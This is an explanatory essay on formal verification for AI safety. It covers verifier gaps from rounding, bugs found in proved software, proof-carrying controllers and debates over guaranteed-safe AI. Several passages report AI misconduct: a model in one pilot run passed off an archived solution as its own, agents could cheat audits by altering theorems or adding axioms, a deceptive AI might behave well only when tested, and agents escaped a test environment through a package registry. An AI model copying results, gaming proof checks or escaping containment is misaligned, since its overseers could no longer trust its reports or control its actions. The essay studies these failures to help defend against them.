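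An exact checker proves a fact about a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results. In the common single-precision format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, so a network that adds 1 to this number and then subtracts 16,777,216 gets 0 instead of 1. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that an attacker can use such differences. They took image classifiers that had been declared robust to small changes in certain images by a verifier whose calculations left out rounding. They adjusted the brightness of an image until the claim was only just true, then found permitted changes that made the real program misclassify it.

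One way to account for rounding error is to prove the property with a safety margin larger than the error can be, which requires a proved limit on the error. Another is to model the rounding exactly, which makes verification much harder. Even an exact model may hold for only one kind of hardware, because the order of additions affects the result and can vary between processors.

Network size is also a limit, because n ReLUs can produce up to 2^n cases, though a good verifier rules out most of them in groups. The field's annual competition in 2022 included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but the properties to be verified concerned small changes to particular images. The fastest tools used floating-point arithmetic on graphics processors and did not supply certificates. Users could therefore get an independently checked proof for a network with a few hundred ReLUs, but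 had to trust the verifier for far larger ones.

### Designing a controller together with its proof

Engineers can avoid verifying a large network if they use AI only to design a simpler system. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026), language models propose the numbers in a short formula that steers a spacecraft, but play no part in the flight. Each proposal includes a certificate, a function V of the spacecraft's position and speed that shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. If V starts at 100 and falls by at least 1% at each step, it must be below 1 after 459 steps. A certificate for a docking controller similarly gives a time by which the spacecraft must be close to its target.

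An exact checker tests the certificates during the search on the docking problem, and Lean rechecks the best designs. In one experiment, the program altered earlier designs at random and ranked them by their performance in simulation. When it reserved half the surviving places for certified designs, 515 of 10,120 new designs had valid certificates, compared with none without that rule. Jain and colleagues then looked for new certificates for 9,399 of the uncertified controllers and found two. The others may be safe, but this supports designing a system with its proof in mind rather than looking for a proof afterwards.

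The language models mattered less than they first seemed to. The best ones beat the standard classical methods on two of the three problems, but a classical program that also optimised the certificate then closed most of the gap.

In reviews, separate AI agents found two errors in the surrounding software. The first was that the software used rounded logarithms to calculate the number of steps in a guarantee. For a certificate in which V falls by at least 0.004% per step, it gave 10,000 steps instead of the correct 10,001. The certificate therefore did not support the claim "within 10,000 steps", although one extra second would rarely matter to a docking spacecraft. Jain and colleagues now require exact arithmetic for all the published guarantees, none of which changed as a result.

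The second error was more serious. The audit checked which axioms a proof used by reading a report in the log that Lean produces while processing files. But code in a Lean file can print anything into that log, including a false report, and the original audit accepted a proof of False because of one. A separate program now gets the axioms directly from Lean, and a permanent test checks that the audit rejects a file with a false axiom.

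In a pilot run, a language model found an archived solution on the computer and submitted it as its own, with all 24 numbers identical. The certificate was still valid, so copying did not make the controller less safe, but it spoiled the comparison between search methods. When the researchers hid the archive and repeated the run, the result was 2.6 times worse.

Jain and colleagues also extended the guarantees to cover noisy measurements and rounding in the flight computer. The certificates for docking and for pursuing a moving target hold under both, but they assume a limit on rounding error that Lean has not checked. The mathematical model matters more. The original proofs use a simple approximation of motion that ignores how thrust changes the position within each one-second step. Under a more accurate model, all 24 tested controllers kept some guarantee, but the guaranteed distance from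 the target grew by a factor of 2.9 to 4.7 for the six best pursuit controllers. The original theorems were correct, but someone who relied on them for a real spacecraft would have expected it to get much closer to the target than the more accurate model guarantees.

### Proofs that computers meet deadlines

A car's brake computer has to finish certain calculations on time, however many other tasks it is running. Researchers publish theorems that engineers use to work out the longest possible delay, but several published proofs have contained errors. Prosa is a library of such theorems in Rocq. Proving the results of one paper with it can take several weeks, even for people with some experience.

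Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) built *ProsaBuddy*, an AI system to do this work. One agent divides a theorem into smaller claims, and Rocq checks that the theorem follows from them. Other agents then try to prove each claim. If an attempt fails, the first agent keeps the claims already proved and divides the unproved one again. Using GPT-5.4, ProsaBuddy proved 17 of 24 results from the scheduling literature, while five other systems proved between one and three each. It still proved 15 without seeing the published human proofs, so it was not just translating them. Liu and colleagues wrote the formal statements themselves and chose results close to what the library already covers.

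The agents could cheat by changing the theorem or adding an axiom, so a separate process audits each submission in three steps:

1. Rocq has to accept the file.
2. The proof may contain only commands that advance or inspect it, so an agent can't declare an axiom there.
3. Everything outside the proof has to match the original file, except for imports from two approved libraries.

The third step would catch the redefined plus sign from the earlier Lean example. But the audit inspects the source text, not the finished proof object. Besides the kernel, Liu and colleagues therefore have to trust Rocq's compiler, the permitted tactics, the two libraries, the program that parses the source, and their own audit script. They have not formally verified the audit. Users of a tool like Comparator, which exports the proof object and rechecks it elsewhere, have to trust less of the software that processed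 the file.

### Answers that come with proofs of compliance

The tools described so far deliver a proof about a program or a design. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a proof to each answer or decision of an AI system. An authority would publish a regulation as a decidable test on pairs of inputs and outputs. The AI would return its answer with a proof that the input and answer pass the test, and independent programs would check the proof before anyone acts on the answer. Avni and colleagues built working examples for calculating taxes, checking that a self-driving car follows the rules, and making recommendations transparent.

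In the tax example, the input might be a signed income statement and the output the amount due. Since the test is decidable, a tax office could in principle run it on both without any proof. A proof helps when the test would take too long to run, or when people want to see which rules led to the result.

The more distinctive part of the proposal is a record of which answer the user acted on and when, which an ordinary proof checker's verdict does not show. Before acting, the user enters a cryptographic commitment in a ledger that nobody can later alter. The commitment fixes the question, the regulation, the answer, the proof, the checker version and the time, without revealing them. If an auditor asks for the proof after an accident, the user can't substitute a better one or claim that the AI gave a different answer.

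Avni and colleagues exclude free-form text, the correctness of the regulation's formal version, and the authenticity of the inputs. Input authenticity would matter most for the car. If a faulty sensor records 45 kilometres per hour when the car is travelling at 60, the proof can correctly show that the recorded speed is within a limit of 50, and the ledger will preserve the wrong speed along with the proof.

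## Bugs found in software that had been proved correct

Some programs with machine-checked proofs have been around long enough for people to look for bugs by testing them, reading their code and using them. The best-documented cases are a compiler, three distributed systems, an operating system kernel and a compression library. People found dozens of bugs in them, almost all outside the code that the proofs covered.

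### A compiler under random testing

CompCert is a compiler for most of the C language. A proof checked in Coq shows that the machine code behaves as the C program should. The proof covers the stages that optimise and translate the program. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested CompCert alongside ten other compilers.

They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that have exactly one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the final values of the variables. If one compiler disagreed with the majority, it probably had a bug. This vote could fail if several compilers made the same mistake, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. (Lean's kernel and Nanoda did share a bug.)

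Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The first mistranslation they found in CompCert was of this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }
```

The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, so −1 is always smaller and the function should return 1. CompCert's version returned 0, which is the answer you get by treating −1 as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in the unproved stage that reads the C source and prepares it for the proved stages.

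Two more bugs came from the proof's mathematical model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field for it can't hold anything below −32,768. The model did not include this limit, so the code was correct in the model. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, caught the error. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes but did not say which part of CompCert caused them.

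The other compilers all had bugs in their middle stages, which do most of the optimising. Yang and colleagues found none in CompCert's middle stages, which its proof covers. By early 2011 they had tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could not find a mistranslation using Csmith. By then CompCert's main developer had also extended the proof to some of the conversions that had gone wrong. These results are strong evidence that the proof helps prevent bugs, because ten compilers without such a proof failed the same kind of test. The evidence does not cover floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, which Csmith's programs did not use.

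### Three distributed systems

A distributed system may keep copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives if one crashes. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are hard to implement. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes that had been proved correct. IronFleet and Verdi aim to make a group of servers behave like a single server. Chapar makes a weaker guarantee, that anyone who sees an update can also see the earlier updates it depends on.

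The researchers spent more than eight months reading code and running tests in which packets arrived twice or in the wrong order and disk operations failed. They found 16 bugs:

- 11 were in or around the *shim layer*, the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk.
- 2 were in specifications.
- 3 were in the verification tools.

They looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols and found none.

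Several bugs in the shim layer were ordinary programming errors. Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not check for these characters inside a command, so a client could hide a second command within the first. Verdi also erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar applied an update again if the network delivered it twice, which could overwrite newer data and violate Chapar's proved guarantee. As its developers replied, the guarantee holds if the network behaves as their model assumes, but the unproved code used a network protocol that allows duplicates.

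One of the 11 bugs involved code that Coq had generated from a proved function. The function lists the log entries that a server has missed, and it calls itself once for each entry. When a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, these calls used up the memory reserved for them and the program crashed. The function would have returned the right list, but the proof did not account for the memory it needed.

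The worst tool failure required two bugs. IronFleet packaged the solver z3 with incompatible libraries, so z3 crashed when it started. The build program should have reported this, but it stopped reading the verifier's output after a first message that listed no errors, and missed a second message reporting the crash. It then reported that every program had passed, even one that asserted something false. Both bugs were outside the part of the verifier that handles proofs.

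One bug was in IronFleet's specification, which did not require the program to discard duplicate requests, although the program did so. Most applications need each request to take effect exactly once. Otherwise, a packet that arrives twice could charge a bank customer twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the duplicate check by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of the property did not include this requirement. They added a comment to the code to clarify this.

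For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues read a year of bug reports for four widely used distributed systems without proofs. Of 555 serious bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and each system had at least one protocol bug. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because these products have far more features and users than the prototypes. The difference in protocol bugs is still encouraging. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components of the three prototypes, had no bugs in its shim layer.

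### seL4

seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls what each may access. On 29 July 2009 its developers completed an Isabelle proof that its C code does exactly what its specification describes. That version had about 8,700 lines of C. The proof had roughly 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools and libraries. Later proofs show that the kernel isolates programs from one another, and for some processors the proofs extend to the machine code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

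According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code, now about 10,000 lines, in more than 15 years of testing and use. This is the developers' own count, but the code has been public since 2014, so others have had plenty of time to contradict it. In the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel.

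The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users still have to take on trust:

- About 340 lines of assembly code, in the 32-bit Arm version, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel in the right state.
- The processor works as the model predicts, and the kernel manages its caches (small, fast memories) correctly.
- No other device overwrites the kernel's memory.
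- For confidentiality, the model includes every channel through which information can leak.

The Foundation states that the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. One program may be able to learn about another by measuring how long its own memory accesses take, since those times depend on what the other program has left in the processor's caches. An operating system could clear this information before each switch between programs. But Sison (2026) cites tests in which one x86 and two Arm platforms had no instruction for clearing much of it, so some of these leaks, called timing channels, could not be prevented. Researchers are extending seL4's proofs to cover protection against timing channels, but the protection needs processors that provide the necessary operations.

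In July 2026, some of the proof's other assumptions also turned out to be wrong. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a bug on 32-bit Arm processors that let a program with enough permissions crash the whole system. The kernel performed cache operations on memory without checking that it was still in use. The bug was in every earlier version, including verified ones. The proof did not rule it out because it assumes that cache operations work. A second bug, also in verified versions, let one thread overwrite another thread's value in a processor register. The most dangerous bug let an attacker run any code inside the kernel, but it affected only unverified x86 versions. Two earlier releases, in July 2024 and November 2025, had also fixed crashes in unverified versions.

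A verified version of seL4 also contains unverified code, so a critical crash in such a version is consistent with the claim that the verified code has no defects. Someone who buys a product labeled "verified" could easily miss this distinction.

For the next release, 17.0.0, the developers audited the code outside the proofs. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues. The developers are also extending the proofs. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of seL4's verification, reports that in June it finished the correctness proof of a RISC-V version for systems that run critical and less critical tasks together, and in August the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. According to the notes for release 16.0.0, work on these correctness proofs uncovered several of the issues fixed in that release. Carneiro's work on Lean4Lean similarly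 exposed bugs in Lean.

### lean-zip

People wrote nearly all the proofs above, but ten AI agents wrote *lean-zip*, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, along with its proofs. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the same data.

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who later traced the Collatz bug, had a Claude agent attack the library. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes the experiment. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up when it learned that the code had been proved correct. Gopinathan also removed optional links to the original zlib, so that any bug would be in the Lean version or the software it depends on.

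Claude used *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many random or malformed inputs. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including the code that unpacks ZIP files, and used other tools to detect memory errors. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 executions, the fuzzers found four inputs that caused crashes. Claude found two bugs, but no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

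The first was in Lean's runtime, the same memory-managing software that had the overflowing counter. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed data. Claude's file was 156 bytes long but listed that size as 2^64 − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. To store n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24 bytes of memory. For this file, that is 2^64 + 23, which wraps around to 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into them, so any data beyond the reserved space would overwrite whatever came next in memory. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this bug. A fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan updated the post.

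The second bug was in lean-zip's archive parser. It requested as much memory as the size recorded in the file, without comparing that number with the file's actual size. If a tiny file had a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the program ran out of memory and stopped. The standard `unzip` program checks the recorded size against the actual size first. Nobody had written a specification for the parser, so it had not been proved correct.

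Neither bug refutes the theorem, since neither causes data smaller than a gigabyte to change when lean-zip compresses and then decompresses it. The theorem is about two mathematical functions on sequences of bytes and does not involve files, headers or memory limits. It also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, whereas an attacker would construct the archive by other means. Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, although lean-zip has further theorems about the compression format.

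Both bugs still matter to anyone who runs lean-zip on a server that accepts uploads, because the server runs the parser and the runtime as well as the proved functions. A stranger could use the parser bug to stop the program by uploading a 156-byte file. The runtime bug is potentially worse because attackers can sometimes use memory errors to take control of a program, and the theorem would then no longer apply to what the server does. Gopinathan demonstrated the overflow but not a takeover.

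The absence of memory errors in lean-zip's own code is weak evidence for correctness proofs, because Lean normally prevents code from reading or writing outside an array whether or not anyone has proved the code correct. The tools also found no memory errors in the parser's own code, which had no theorems. Gopinathan credits verification for the absence of errors, while Claude, which did not know about the proofs, attributed it to Lean's type system. The CompCert study is better evidence because it looked for wrong results and compared CompCert with other compilers.

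### The cases compared by layer

The table shows where people found the bugs. It leaves out CompCert's crashes, since their location is unknown.

| Layer | CompCert | Three distributed systems | seL4 | lean-zip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved code | No mistranslations found | No protocol bugs found | No correctness defects since 2009, according to its developers | No bugs found |
| Specification | 2 bugs, from a gap in the processor model | 2 bugs | No count published | No bugs reported, but none existed for the parser |
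| Unverified surroundings | 6 bugs | 11 bugs, including a crash in code generated from a proved function | Bugs in boot code, cache operations and switching between programs | 1 bug, in the parser |
| Tools and runtime | None reported | 3 bugs | Small defects in what the proof assumed about compilers | 1 bug, in Lean's runtime |
| Hardware | Not studied | Not studied | Small defects in assumptions, and open timing channels | Not studied |

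The numbers are not failure rates. Gopinathan's search took a weekend, the study of the distributed systems took more than eight months, and seL4 has had more than 15 years of use. People also looked in different places. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, and they say they may have missed bugs elsewhere. An empty cell for hardware means only that nobody looked there.

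Six programs are also a small sample. Specialists wrote most of them and chose tasks that suited proof, such as translating a program or keeping copies of data consistent. Still, very different searches gave the same result for the proved code. The bugs outside it were often in small components, typically only a few hundred lines long in the distributed systems, so testers know where to start. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these components that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

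These results are harder to apply to proofs by an untrusted AI. Fonseca and colleagues explain the lack of protocol bugs by redundancy. Proved code can violate its intended property only if the programmer makes a mistake in the code and another mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it. Honest authors seldom make two mistakes that match, but an untrusted AI might do so deliberately.

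Like a second checker, this protects less against an AI that can search for a gap by trial and error. Fonseca and colleagues automated such a search on IronFleet with a tool that disabled random pieces of code until the program no longer discarded duplicates but still passed. The search took an average of between 18 and 8,015 attempts, depending on the function.

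## Stating the safety of an AI system as a theorem

The specifications of the verified programs in the previous section describe memory, messages and machine code. A theorem that an AI system is safe may also have to describe laboratories, human drivers or a power grid. Researchers have proposed ways to state such theorems, but critics doubt that anyone can state one for the most serious dangers.

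### Proofs as a condition for action

Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Under their proposal, the design software, computer chips, DNA synthesis machine and drones would not work without a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose *provable contracts*, which combine formal rules with secure hardware that checks compliance before allowing a physical action. The rules might require a proof, or only a valid digital signature. A *meta-contract* would limit how people can create or change other contracts, for example by requiring a vote. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that the highest meta-contract might encode basic human values, which would be much harder to formalise than a voting procedure. They would use the contracts to protect nuclear weapons and biological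 laboratories first, then the chips that run advanced AI.

They expect most of the programs with proofs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. AI would discover a useful algorithm, then rewrite it as code with a proof. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy example, a network that had learned to add. An automatic tool turned the network's algorithm into Python code, and his group then proved in Dafny that it adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Unlike addition, most tasks people give to chatbots have no exact definition.

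In 2024 researchers also tried to prove facts directly about small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. A year later, a specialist in formal methods concluded that the same approach would require far too many resources for a transformer in actual use. Omohundro agrees that verifying transformers directly is unlikely to be practical. He relies on *gatekeepers*, which stand between the AI and the world and check what it proposes to do.

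### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components needed to guarantee that an AI system is safe. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's behaviour affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

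The world model is necessary because harm depends on what happens in the world. A rule about outputs can forbid a lift controller from sending the command "open" between floors, but proving that nobody falls into the shaft also requires knowing what the doors do when they receive a command and when they receive none.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for dangerous AI. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without help, it probably fails less than once per million miles. (A car with that failure rate would still have a 37% chance of covering the distance without a failure.) But the estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may learn to drive more aggressively around such cars. A deceptive AI could also behave well whenever it detects a test.

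The guarantees need not be absolute. A verifier may prove that an accident never happens in the model, or that its probability is below some bound. Where neither is possible, it may give an estimate that approaches a correct bound as the computation runs longer. This last guarantee is weaker because the remaining error may be unknown.

Suppose an AI drives a lift down towards the bottom of its shaft. In the world model, the brake reduces the lift's speed by at least 1 metre per second every second, so a lift moving at v metres per second can stop within v²/2 metres. Each second the AI proposes a speed for the next second, and a gatekeeper accepts it only if, after that second, the brake could still stop the lift before it hits the bottom.

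At 2 metres per second, the lift needs 2 metres to stop. With 5 metres left, the gatekeeper lets it continue at that speed for another second, because 3 metres will remain. A further second would leave only 1 metre, too little to stop in, so the gatekeeper applies the brake and the lift stops with at least 1 metre to spare. The invariant is that the remaining distance is at least v²/2. The proof holds whatever speeds the AI chooses. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of Dalrymple's co-authors, recommends a design like this, in which a simple backup controller takes over before the AI can make recovery impossible.

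The proof needs only a lower limit on the brake's strength, not its exact strength or the lift's weight. A model like this is a *sound over-approximation*, which means it allows everything that can really happen, and usually more. If a worn brake produces only half the assumed deceleration, the lift needs 4 metres to stop and hits the bottom. The proof is still valid, but the model no longer includes everything the real brake can do.

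Dalrymple worked at ARIA, a British public research agency whose Safeguarded AI programme funds work of this kind. In early 2025 a supporter of the approach acknowledged that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, but pointed to many projects funded by ARIA and others that should test it. By then some specialists had narrowed their aims to proofs for the software that confines an AI or runs vital infrastructure, as one layer of defence among several.

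The 2026 demonstrations described earlier are also narrow. Jain and colleagues' spacecraft controllers rely on a simplified model of motion. Avni and colleagues' tax calculations need almost no model of the world, because the regulation compares an input with an output.

### Objections from the physical world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody will soon be able to describe the relevant parts of the physical world precisely enough to obtain strong guarantees about them. He adds that a proof that drones can't crash would be worth a great deal of money even without new dangers from AI, so if such proofs were remotely practical, several real examples should come to mind.

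His best example is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that its software would not fail because of internal bugs. Their proof did not cover the descent or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. If so, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

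Dickson also doubts that anyone can define the harms precisely. A real photograph can mislead people in the wrong context, so a formal definition of misinformation can't depend only on whether the picture is real. The harm also depends on who sees it and what they do next, which the chatbot's developers can't know in advance.

Even a perfect model needs data about the initial state of what it simulates. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about one millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would require about 1.4 billion terabytes. Dickson concludes that the data for precise simulations of people will not exist soon.

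Finally, someone who receives a proof about a machine has to know that it describes the machine in front of them. A kernel can check the proof, but it can't check that the wiring matches the diagram or that the factory added no backdoor. Dickson therefore expects any guarantee about a physical system to require intensive, continuing inspections. Users of a chatbot on the internet can't inspect the system at all.

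The argument from missing examples has become weaker since 2024, because AI systems have made proofs much easier to produce. But Dickson placed most of the difficulty in modelling and specification, where a better prover helps less. He also argued that AI at the level of human experts might add little, since experts had already worked on these models for millions of hours. That seems too pessimistic if AI can supply far more labour than all those experts together. Even so, much of what is missing in biology has to come from experiments, and extra labour does not make living cells grow faster.

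### Limits instead of exact predictions

Martinez Suñe, a commenter on Dickson's essay, objects that guaranteed safe AI does not require a failure rate of zero, because the specification may contain probabilities. The objection is fair for Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition includes probabilistic guarantees. But Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of a guaranteed solution and of AI that can't do what is provably impossible, which invites readers to expect a failure rate of zero.

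Omohundro replied to Dickson that he agreed with most of his points but drew different conclusions. He argued that engineers can design new systems with a proof in mind, so they don't have to verify existing ones. He added that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday phenomena. Other participants disputed this, and one pointed out that scientists usually can't calculate how materials behave from the fundamental laws, so they rely on approximations and measurements for each application. Knowing the laws therefore doesn't provide a model usable in a proof.

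Omohundro's example of a weight on a spring makes his case better. The weight obeys m·x″ = −k·x, where m is its mass, x its distance from the resting point, x″ its acceleration and k the stiffness of the spring. Its total energy, ½mv² + ½kx², where v is its speed, never changes. Using this fact is easier than simulating the motion moment by moment. If the energy is E, x can never exceed √(2E/k). With 1 joule of energy and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from its resting point.

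This limit holds forever, and proving it requires only an upper limit on the initial energy, not the exact starting position and speed. Dalrymple's co-author makes the same general reply to Dickson's point about initial conditions. Precise predictions need complete data, but a proof that some quantity stays below a limit often does not. Friction only reduces the weight's energy, so it can't break the limit, but a person pushing the weight can. A safety proof against an adversary must therefore also include a limit on the pushes.

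Useful limits may not exist for the systems that people worry about. If the lift's model allowed the brake to have no effect, it would include every real brake, but nobody could prove that a moving lift stops. Similarly, if the limits in a model of human behaviour were wide enough to include everyone, it might be impossible to prove any useful action safe. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, since the proposal covers AI that may be able to exploit human psychology.

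Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. The commenter approves of monitoring a system while it runs, but says this would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This second objection applies only to an unconditional guarantee. The lift proof relies on an assumption about the brake, and measuring the brake tests that assumption, which the proof cannot do.

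Suppose the worn brake engages with 3 metres left, and after half a second a monitor detects that the lift isn't slowing enough. The lift has about 2.1 metres left and is moving at 1.75 metres per second. If a second brake restores the assumed deceleration, the lift stops within another 1.5 metres. Monitoring helps here because the deviation is detectable before any harm occurs and a backup still works. It would help less if the accident were the first detectable sign of a fault.

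### A hard case: dangerous DNA

Both sides use DNA synthesis as an example, but they often have different theorems in mind. The table lists four conditions that a synthesis machine might check before it makes a sequence.

| Condition | What people have to define | Can they state it exactly today? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence can't harm anyone | Harm, and every way a sequence could cause it | No | Nothing, if the definition is right |
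| It codes for no protein that could help a virus enter human cells | How proteins interact at the surface of a cell | Only roughly | Harm by other routes |
| It matches nothing on a list of known pathogens | The list, and what counts as a match | Yes | Dangers that are not on the list |
| An approving body has signed it | The test for a valid signature | Yes | Mistakes by the approving body |

Dickson's objections are strongest against the first condition. He argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Dickson took the condition from Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote that design software would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans".

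Dalrymple's co-author proposes the second condition. One would model each of a virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair could let it in. This avoids simulating a body, but the co-author accepts that it would also reject some useful gene therapies. A sequence that passes the check could still be harmful. Dickson mentions that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a sequence into a cell's DNA, without relying on the virus's own means of entry.

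The co-author admits that the full plan is too hard for current capabilities. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biology such proposals need would take something like a thousand years of progress. He means the figure as an expression of disbelief rather than a forecast, but he gives concrete reasons for it, including the large share of human RNA whose function nobody knows.

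Omohundro's reply to Dickson relies on the fourth condition. Biohazard laboratories already have committees that approve risky work, and he wants synthesis machines to require the committees' digital signatures. A proof could then show that the machine's software never starts a synthesis unless the signature check succeeds. This is an ordinary theorem about a program, and engineers could attempt it today.

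The theorem doesn't cover the biological judgement, which the approving body has to make without a proof. It also assumes that nobody can forge a signature. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe this about the methods in common use but haven't proved it. For attacks on the hardware, Omohundro wants sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys. Someone would then have to show that the sensors work on the real machine, which again raises Dickson's question of whether the machine matches its proof.

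Omohundro also notes that anyone can buy a synthesis machine without such controls for a few thousand dollars. A proof about new machines doesn't cover existing ones, so his proposal also needs laws, inspections and replacements. It would still be an improvement, because the machine would enforce a committee's decision, but that is much weaker than a proof that the machine can't make anything harmful.

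### An easier case: writing outside memory

A rule that a program must not write outside its own memory is much easier to state. Suppose the program may write only to addresses 8,192 to 12,287. Before each write, it takes a number i and computes the address as 8,192 plus the remainder when i is divided by 4,096. The remainder is between 0 and 4,095 for every possible i, including one that an attacker chooses, so the address is always in the permitted range.

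Dickson's objections have much less force here. Every term in the rule has an exact definition. The world model describes the processor's instructions, which engineers designed to follow written rules, although the processor still has to work as described. The proof covers any initial memory contents, so nobody has to measure the initial conditions. The recipient can also check the proof against the program that arrived, as with Necula and Lee's packet filters.

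A program that obeys this rule can still do harm elsewhere. In the debate with Omohundro, one programmer described software that sends ordinary requests to a database server on the internet and accidentally triggers an unknown bug there. Proving that this can't happen would require a model of every server the program might contact, including its undiscovered bugs. It is therefore much easier to prove that a program resists attack than to prove that it is no threat to anything else.

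Other properties that people can state exactly also concern events a device can register. For example, a property might require that a computation stay within a fixed number of steps, that a power line carry no more than a certain current, or that nobody log in without valid credentials. Tegmark and Omohundro call the last one quite easy to specify. The formula may be short, but it does not exclude a thief who logs in with a stolen password, and the procedure for resetting passwords needs a specification too.

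Nobody can yet write comparable formulas for "does not deceive", "does not manipulate" or "does not help anyone cause harm". Dalrymple's co-author concedes that the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. They recommend it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and aim to confine a powerful AI rather than give it good goals. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. The two positions are compatible, because a verified computer system could make it much harder for an AI to escape or break into other machines, but users would still have to decide which of the AI's answers to believe.

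### The July 2026 escape

According to Kang and Kim, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped OpenAI's test environment through a package registry, which supplied them with software. The registry was the only part of the environment with internet access, and that access was limited. In the tests, it was treated as a channel for fetching packages, but the deployed registry could do more. Kang and Kim conclude that the environment as modelled could have had a valid safety proof and the agents would still have escaped.

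In an isolated environment, a monitor blocks forbidden actions, so no one has to prove that the AI inside is safe. But this works only if every way out passes through the monitor, and Kang and Kim point out that someone has to establish that too. In July, the registry provided a way out that the monitor did not control.

Nobody had written a safety proof for the environment, so their conclusion rests on a thought experiment. How much a proof would have helped depends on how the engineers would have modelled the registry.

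The engineers would have found the problem if they had used a more cautious model, in which the registry might send any message to any address it could reach. Their attempt to prove isolation would have failed, because the agents might get the registry to send a message for them. The engineers could then have disconnected the registry, replaced it with a fixed collection of packages, or tried to prove that its actual code does nothing except fetch packages. That proof might take a lot of work, as the seL4 proof did.

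Such caution helps only with components that the engineers know about. If a forgotten cable connects the environment to another network, it will be missing from even a cautious model. Someone therefore has to inspect the deployed system and compare it with the model, and repeat this after each change.

A single incident can show that a gap between a model and a real system is enough for an escape, but not how often such gaps occur or whether proved environments fail less often than tested ones. The searches for bugs in verified software are better evidence on those two questions.

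### Four places where risk remains

Kang and Kim list four conditions that have to hold before an accepted safety proof means that the deployed system is safe.

| Where the risk remains | What has to be true | How people can look for a fault |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier | It accepts only valid proofs | Run independent checkers, or prove the verifier correct |
| The formal system | It proves no contradiction | Prove it consistent in a stronger system, or search for a contradiction |
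| The definitions | The formal statement expresses what people mean by safety | Read it, test it and look for unwanted consequences |
| The match with reality | The deployed system does nothing that the model rules out | Inspect and monitor the deployed system |

The first two conditions are universal claims about formal objects. The other two require judgement about what people want and how a real system behaves, which no kernel can supply.

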